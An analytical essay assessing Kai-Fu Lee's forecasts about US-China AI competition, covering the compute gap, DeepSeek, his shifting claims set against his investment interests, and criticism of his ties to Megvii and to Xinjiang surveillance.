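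Large language models are a form of deep learning, so it is debatable whether they count as a new breakthrough. If they do, Lee's warning was sound but he misjudged the odds of a breakthrough. He could have known better, because Google researchers had published the transformer, the design ChatGPT relies on, in 2017. If language models are only deep learning on a larger scale, the failure of his forecast is more serious, because building them would be implementation, the kind of work at which he expected China to win.

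The second reading has much to support it. OpenAI got ahead largely by training a published design on more text with more computing power. Lee thought AI needed computing power, among other things, but he did not expect it to set the two countries apart. The US government has since restricted China's access to the best chips. In March 2025, American computing clusters had the equivalent of 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Chinese clusters had 110,000, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that *US vs China* reproduces. The count covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, so the true ratio could be quite different.

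DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to the best American models and, by the company's own account, needed much less computing power. DeepSeek's success supports Lee's view that good engineers can catch up quickly once others have shown what is possible. It does not support his argument about data, because DeepSeek had no large consumer business to collect data from.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed a great deal. Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, based on a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In early 2023 the lead was between 17.5 and 31.6 points. The older figure is a range, probably because it combines several tests, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Votes on everyday questions may also miss differences that show up in harder work.

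Lee said in October 2025, according to VentureBeat, that Chinese companies had overtaken Meta's Llama, previously the top open-weight model. The strongest models overall are still American and closed. China is much closer to parity with the US than it seemed in 2023, but this progress came three years later than Lee forecast.

### What Lee has said since

Lee remained confident for some years after the book. In 2020 he described a "US-China AI duopoly" to Project Syndicate and repeated the same four advantages. Lee (2021), in *Five Ways AI Will Put China Ahead*, predicted that AI and other new technologies would allow China to lead the world in science and technology within 20 years, a deadline that is still 15 years away.

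Lee's view had changed little by April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. "I certainly stand by the point that data is the new oil," he told a former Sinovation colleague who had moved to the investment firm Baillie Gifford (Evdaimon (2023), in *AI Superpowers*). He mentioned healthcare as a field where China could still gather data more easily. He also thought companies could get around the US chip restrictions by using a larger number of weaker chips, except where they needed results instantly. His own company, 01.AI, soon tested this advice, and he later described its experience of making do with Chinese chips as "not fun".

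In January 2025 Lee predicted that 2025 would be the year of AI apps and that China would "shine again" in them. China did stand out in AI that month, but for DeepSeek's model rather than for an app built on another company's model. Lee's own company had just given up most of its model training, and it later gave up on consumer apps too.

By October 2025, Lee had moved from forecasting a single winner to expecting China and the United States to lead in different areas. Speaking by video to a conference in San Francisco, he said China was ahead in affordable robots and would pull ahead in consumer AI, according to VentureBeat. He said the United States led in research and would lead in selling AI to businesses, because Chinese companies were not used to paying for software subscriptions. He also said the ten highest-rated open models were all Chinese, but expected most of the money to stay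 with closed ones. This position is more careful than the one in his book and fits the evidence better.

In November 2026 Lee estimated that Chinese open-weight models were six to 12 months behind those of the leading American companies. He called doubts about China's ability to make breakthroughs valid and said the United States was "way ahead" in making them, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*. Lee had also granted the American lead in research in 2018. But at the time he thought it hardly mattered, because another breakthrough was unlikely and Chinese companies could quickly copy whatever American researchers published.

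Lee now puts more weight on motive. He said Chinese companies want to make money and are not trying to be first to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a US House committee that the Chinese government similarly aims to put AI to use, not to reach AGI. If so, a lag of several months in the best models may matter less to China than Americans assume. But Lee's advice never to doubt that Chinese companies will find a way to make money so far rests more on hope than on evidence for language models. Only a year earlier, he had said that a Chinese replacement for the software subscription would not appear "anytime soon".

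## The objections: a financial stake and surveillance

Few people have done as much as Lee to persuade Western audiences that China is strong in AI, and he makes money when people believe it. Investors then pay more for the shares his funds hold, officials give Chinese AI companies money and orders, and engineers are more willing to join those companies. Some critics also object that part of the money came from Megvii, which sold facial recognition systems to Chinese government agencies and which the US government accuses of helping to repress Uyghurs.

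### The conflict of interest

This charge can hold even if Lee believes everything he says. An investor in Chinese AI may become too optimistic because he spends his days with founders who expect to succeed and has to keep telling pension funds and city governments that the sector will grow.

MIT Technology Review made the point in passing in 2018, when it called Lee well placed to understand the AI race "even if he isn't altogether unbiased". Sinovation Ventures apparently did not mind the remark, since it appears in *The US is hastening its own decline in AI*, an excerpt from the article that the firm posted on its own website. The neighbouring post was headlined "Why China will win the global race for complete AI dominance", so the firm evidently saw such coverage as good publicity.

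In January 2025 The Wire China said Lee also had a "reputation-making thesis to protect". James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, joked to the magazine that Lee could hardly announce that China would be the AI superpower and then say, "Oh sorry, just kidding." A forecaster can have a reputation to protect without owning any shares, but Lee's is also worth money because it helps him raise funds and win customers.

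Lee also has a political reason to be careful. Until 2013 he often criticised censorship on the social network Weibo, where he had some 52 million followers. That year he was suspended from the site for three days, and he and other prominent users attended a dinner with the head of China's internet regulator. An unnamed expert who knew Lee told The Wire China that the official threatened them all. Lee confirms that he attended but denies this account. By 2015 he had stopped posting about politics. His later silence about the Chinese state may therefore be due more to caution than to profit, though the two are hard to separate because government bodies invest in his funds.

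In Lee's defence, his role at Sinovation was always public. Project Syndicate introduced him as the firm's chairman and chief executive before asking him to compare the two countries, and his own slides listed its AI companies. Anyone who read *AI Superpowers* knew that its author ran a venture firm. But to discount a particular example, such as Mobike or Smart Finance, a reader also had to know that Sinovation had invested in it.

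Broadcasters disclosed some of these holdings but not others. In FRONTLINE's PBS documentary *In the Age of AI* (2019), the narrator said that Lee had invested in Megvii. But right after Lee called China "the new Saudi Arabia" of data, the film used Smart Finance as an example without mentioning Sinovation's stake in it. CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, the transcript of a *60 Minutes* report, identified Megvii's brand Face++ as one of Lee's investments. CBS first reported that Lee had funded 140 AI start-ups, then corrected the number to 50. The broadcasters were responsible for these choices and mistakes, and Lee may have told them more than they used.

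Another defence is that investors, unlike commentators, risk money on their judgement. This is only partly true of a venture capitalist, because a fund's limited partners bear most of the losses and the firm collects its yearly fee either way. Lee mainly risks his ability to raise the next fund. 01.AI is better evidence that he means what he says, because he staked his reputation and several years of work on it. But the company's retreat from training large models shows that his sincere beliefs can be wrong.

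### His claims and his interests

If Lee said whatever suited his investments, he would rarely say anything that hurt them. The table lists some of his claims alongside his interests at the time.

| Date | Lee's claim | His interest | Fits the charge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China will catch up with the US in about five years | Sinovation raised two funds that year and another in 2019 | Yes |
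| 2018 | The US is neglecting basic AI research and should invest more | Nearly all his investments were in China | No |
| January 2025 | China will "shine again" in AI apps | 01.AI was preparing to launch apps | Yes |
| October 2025 | The US will lead in selling AI to businesses | 01.AI sells AI to businesses | Mostly no |
| September 2026 | Now is the best time for Chinese AI companies to go abroad | About half of 01.AI's business is outside China | Yes |
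| November 2026 | The US is "way ahead" in breakthroughs | 01.AI hopes to list in 2027 | Mostly no |
| November 2026 | Open-weight models are not a state effort | 01.AI builds on these models, sells abroad and had just taken state money | Yes |

Lee gave the advice about going abroad at a trade and investment fair, according to 观点新媒体's *李开复：现在是中国AI企业出海最好时机 AI应用不能只是摆盆景* (2026). He added that companies would need language skills, cross-cultural work experience and the ability to act as consultants. The report gave his titles at 01.AI and Sinovation but did not mention how much 01.AI depends on foreign customers, whose share Stanciuc had put at half in July. Huxiu's June interview described Lee flying to Central Asia, Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Europe and Africa to meet presidents and chief executives.

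His advice may still be good, given how reluctant Chinese businesses are to pay for software. Lee's own interest is also mixed, because any company that follows his advice could become a competitor. 01.AI would gain mainly if more Chinese companies abroad made foreign buyers more comfortable with Chinese AI.

The concessions count in Lee's favour, though some do little harm to his business interests. 01.AI had stopped competing to build the best models by November 2026. If American companies make the breakthroughs and Chinese companies are good at applying them, 01.AI is in the right business. His remark about selling AI to businesses also helps explain why the company looks for customers abroad. The 2018 warning is harder to explain by self-interest, since Lee was urging the United States to strengthen its research, where it already led.

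Lee has tended to emphasize whatever suited his business at the time. He stressed consumer data when Sinovation owned companies that collected it, apps when 01.AI was building them, and foreign markets once 01.AI was selling there. His financial stake may have biased his claims, or he may have honestly invested where he saw the best prospects. The table is consistent with both explanations, but it suggests that Lee's claims are most useful when his current business gives him no reason to make them.

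### Open-weight models and state money

Lee told Quiroz-Gutierrez in November 2026 that Americans were wrong to see China's open-weight models as an organised government effort to compete with the United States. He said market competition had driven the shift. "Chinese companies are venture funded just like the American companies," he said. "They just want to serve their investors."

About two weeks earlier, 01.AI had made its deal with state investors in Hangzhou. It already had other government ties. It had set up AI industry bases in Neijiang, Sichuan, and in a district of Wuhan, according to 智东西's *融资数亿元，零一万物要搬去DeepSeek大本营了* (2026). It was also helping to develop a Kazakh-language model and a national AI education platform for Kazakhstan. In June, Huxiu ran an analysis headlined with the claim that the company once most like "China's OpenAI" had started earning the government's money.

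State money is common elsewhere in the industry. Investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, according to figures from the data company PitchBook that Quiroz-Gutierrez cited. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined DeepSeek's funding round of nearly $16 billion in October 2026. Lee's comparison with American venture funding is therefore misleading.

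His main claim can still be true. A government can own part of a company without deciding whether the company publishes its models. DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model 21 months before the October round, so money from that round cannot explain the release. Giving a model away also makes commercial sense for a newcomer, because it wins users who would otherwise stay with a better-known rival.

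But if the state is an investor, a company that wants "to serve their investors" also has to serve the state. Hangzhou's offer of money in return for a headquarters is ordinary local development policy and does not amount to a national plan to compete with the United States. Lee would have been more convincing if he had mentioned the deal himself, especially since foreign governments may be warier of Chinese models if they think Beijing is behind them.

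### The facial data remark

On 12 September 2020 Lee told a technology forum in Beijing how Sinovation had helped Megvii in its early days by finding it partners, including Ant and the photo app maker Meitu. *Kai-Fu Lee’s Remarks Set Off Firestorm Over Facial Recognition* (Mo, 2020) reported that Lee said Megvii had collected facial data from these partners. Global Times' *Companies ‘must be open’ about personal data collection* (2020) reported, more bluntly, that Lee said he had helped Megvii obtain the data.

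Ant denied it the same day, saying it had never been in contact with Lee about Megvii or given Megvii any facial data. According to Ant, Megvii had only licensed its software to Ant, which ran it independently, and the two companies no longer worked together on it. Meitu issued a similar denial, and Megvii said it did not ask its partners for user data. The timing was awkward for Ant, which was preparing an IPO that investors expected to value it at about $200 billion.

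Lee apologised on Weibo for what he called a "verbal error" (China Banking News's translation). He said he had helped Megvii find partners but that, as he understood it, the data had always stayed on the partners' servers. Anita Huang, a partner at Sinovation, told Mo that Lee's remarks had been "oversimplified".

The corrected version is plausible, because companies often run a supplier's facial recognition software on their own machines. But everyone who supported it had a reason to do so. Ant had its IPO to protect and was a Megvii shareholder, and Sinovation had invested in both Megvii and Meitu. Lee had worked on AI for more than 30 years and knew the difference between supplying software and collecting data. Without an independent investigation, it is impossible to be sure whether he embellished a story about how useful his firm had been or told the truth and then withdrew it.

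Both possibilities weaken his argument about China's data advantage. If Megvii did receive the faces, part of the advantage came from companies passing on personal data that users had given them for another purpose. Liu Gang, an economist at Nankai University, told Global Times that China had no law clearly prohibiting such use of data, and that this had contributed to the fast growth of its AI sector. If the data never left Ant and Meitu, even an introduction from a well-connected investor did not get a start-up access to it. China's data would then have mainly helped the large companies that already held it, as McAfee had argued about payments.

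The public reaction was also awkward for Lee, who had said in CBS News' *China's greatest natural resource may be its data* that Chinese users did not scrutinise privacy protection as much as Americans did. His remark about Megvii set off a heated discussion on Chinese social media, where people asked whether it was safe for companies to store their facial data.

### Xinjiang and the US sanctions

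In May 2019 the campaign group Human Rights Watch linked Megvii to mass surveillance in Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where most Uyghurs live. It had obtained a copy of an app that police there used to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines personal data and flags people for investigation. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes how officers used it to record details such as a person's height and the colour of their car. The system treated people as suspicious if they used too much electricity or often avoided the front door.

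Human Rights Watch initially reported that the app used Face++ to match people's faces with their identity photos. Megvii replied that it had no relationship with the platform, and later added that its access logs showed no active use of the Face++ account in the app's code. Human Rights Watch checked again and found that the Face++ code in the log-in function did not work. It published a correction and removed Megvii's name from its recommendations. Bloomberg's *Rights Group Corrects Report Tying Megvii to Xinjiang Police* noted that the group stood by its findings about the app itself.

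Nobody has explained how the code got into the app. FinanceAsia's *Megvii's IPO raises question* reported that the accusation had made Megvii's investors nervous and that the company's executives held a conference call to reassure them. In *Rising Chinese AI star Megvii gets caught in the US-China tech war*, Yin Qi, then the chief executive, told Dai that the company's intentions were "pure" and that it wanted AI to change lives for the better.

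The US government later acted against Megvii twice, on other grounds, and against 4Paradigm once:

| Company | US department | Date | Accusation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii | Commerce (Entity List) | 9 October 2019 | Enabling repression and high-tech surveillance in Xinjiang | Exporters need a licence to supply US technology |
| Megvii | Treasury (investment ban) | 16 December 2021 | Developing software to identify and track Uyghurs | Americans may not trade its listed securities |
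| 4Paradigm | Commerce (Entity List) | 2 March 2023 | Acquiring or trying to acquire US goods for China's military modernisation | Exporters need a licence, which officials will normally refuse |

The Commerce Department's case against Megvii is hard to assess. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the department accused 20 Xinjiang police bodies and eight companies together and gave no evidence specific to Megvii. To list a company, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that it is involved in the alleged activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Megvii called its listing "a misunderstanding of our company and our technology", according to FRONTLINE.

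The U.S. Treasury made a more specific accusation in *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*. It said a Megvii subsidiary had developed custom software for surveillance of ethnic minorities, including a program that could recognise a person as Uyghur and automatically alert the authorities. The Treasury did not publish its evidence, and Megvii denied the accusation. The Treasury also said another company, Leon Technology, had helped build the Xinjiang police platform. It did not accuse Megvii of this, which fits the Human Rights Watch correction.

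The Treasury's ban on trading public securities did not cover Megvii's shares, because the company never listed. But the ban would have kept Americans out of the Shanghai IPO.

Megvii is probably still on both lists. The Wire China reported in January 2025 that Megvii had come off the "entity list", but the magazine used that name for the Treasury's list and cited no official notice. A company can come off the actual Entity List only if a committee of several departments votes unanimously to remove it. 4Paradigm was still on the Entity List in January 2025, according to WireScreen data.

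4Paradigm's case concerns the military and has no stated connection to surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) imposed stricter terms on it than on Megvii, including limits on some goods made outside the United States. The notice does not describe what 4Paradigm bought or tried to buy.

### Lee's answers on surveillance

Xiao Qiang, who studies the Chinese internet at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Wire China that social control was China's top priority for AI. He said Lee had invested in companies that produce surveillance technology. "From my perspective, he is a player in Chinese digital authoritarianism," he said. Some American critics go further and regard any investment in Chinese AI as help for the police state, because Chinese companies must obey the Communist Party. By that reasoning, investing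 in a translation app is as objectionable as investing in Megvii. Xiao's criticism is stronger because it concerns what Lee's companies sell.

Lee gave his least convincing answer on *60 Minutes* in January 2019, when Scott Pelley asked about fears that governments would use AI to control people and crush dissent. "As a venture capitalist, we don't invest in this area," Lee said, adding that his firm was not studying the problem deeply. Viewers had already seen Face++, made by Megvii, identify people on the street. Sinovation had invested in Megvii, which was then earning most of its revenue from public safety and traffic systems. Lee may have meant only that he did not back products designed to suppress dissent, but he gave viewers the wrong impression of what his firm owned.

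He also told CBS that the difference between China and the United States was perhaps "a matter of degree", since the US government could obtain card payment records for tax purposes. He did not think anyone in the Chinese government was mining the country's internet and commercial data, because there was too much of it and it was too raw. But Human Rights Watch had reported on the Xinjiang platform almost a year earlier, and police there were already combining data from phones, identity cards and vehicles, however crudely, to decide whom to investigate. His comparison also leaves out that China has no independent courts where people can challenge such surveillance.

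FRONTLINE asked Lee about social control in a film that aired less than a month after the US added Megvii to its Entity List. He replied that AI "can be used for good and for evil" and that every country would be tempted to take it too far. This was more candid than his answer to CBS, though he avoided saying whether China had already done so. Lee also said that he had reduced his stake in Megvii and did not speak for the company. He may have sold shares, or he may have meant that new investors had diluted his holding. His fund still owned some Megvii shares in 2021.

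Lee bears limited responsibility for what Megvii sold, because Sinovation invested before Megvii began selling cameras for cities and a small shareholder cannot choose the company's customers. He is more responsible for how he described the industry. In 2018 he forecast a large Chinese lead in perception AI, which includes facial recognition. Government demand for surveillance was an important part of that market, but Lee said little about it when he presented China's lead as a strength.
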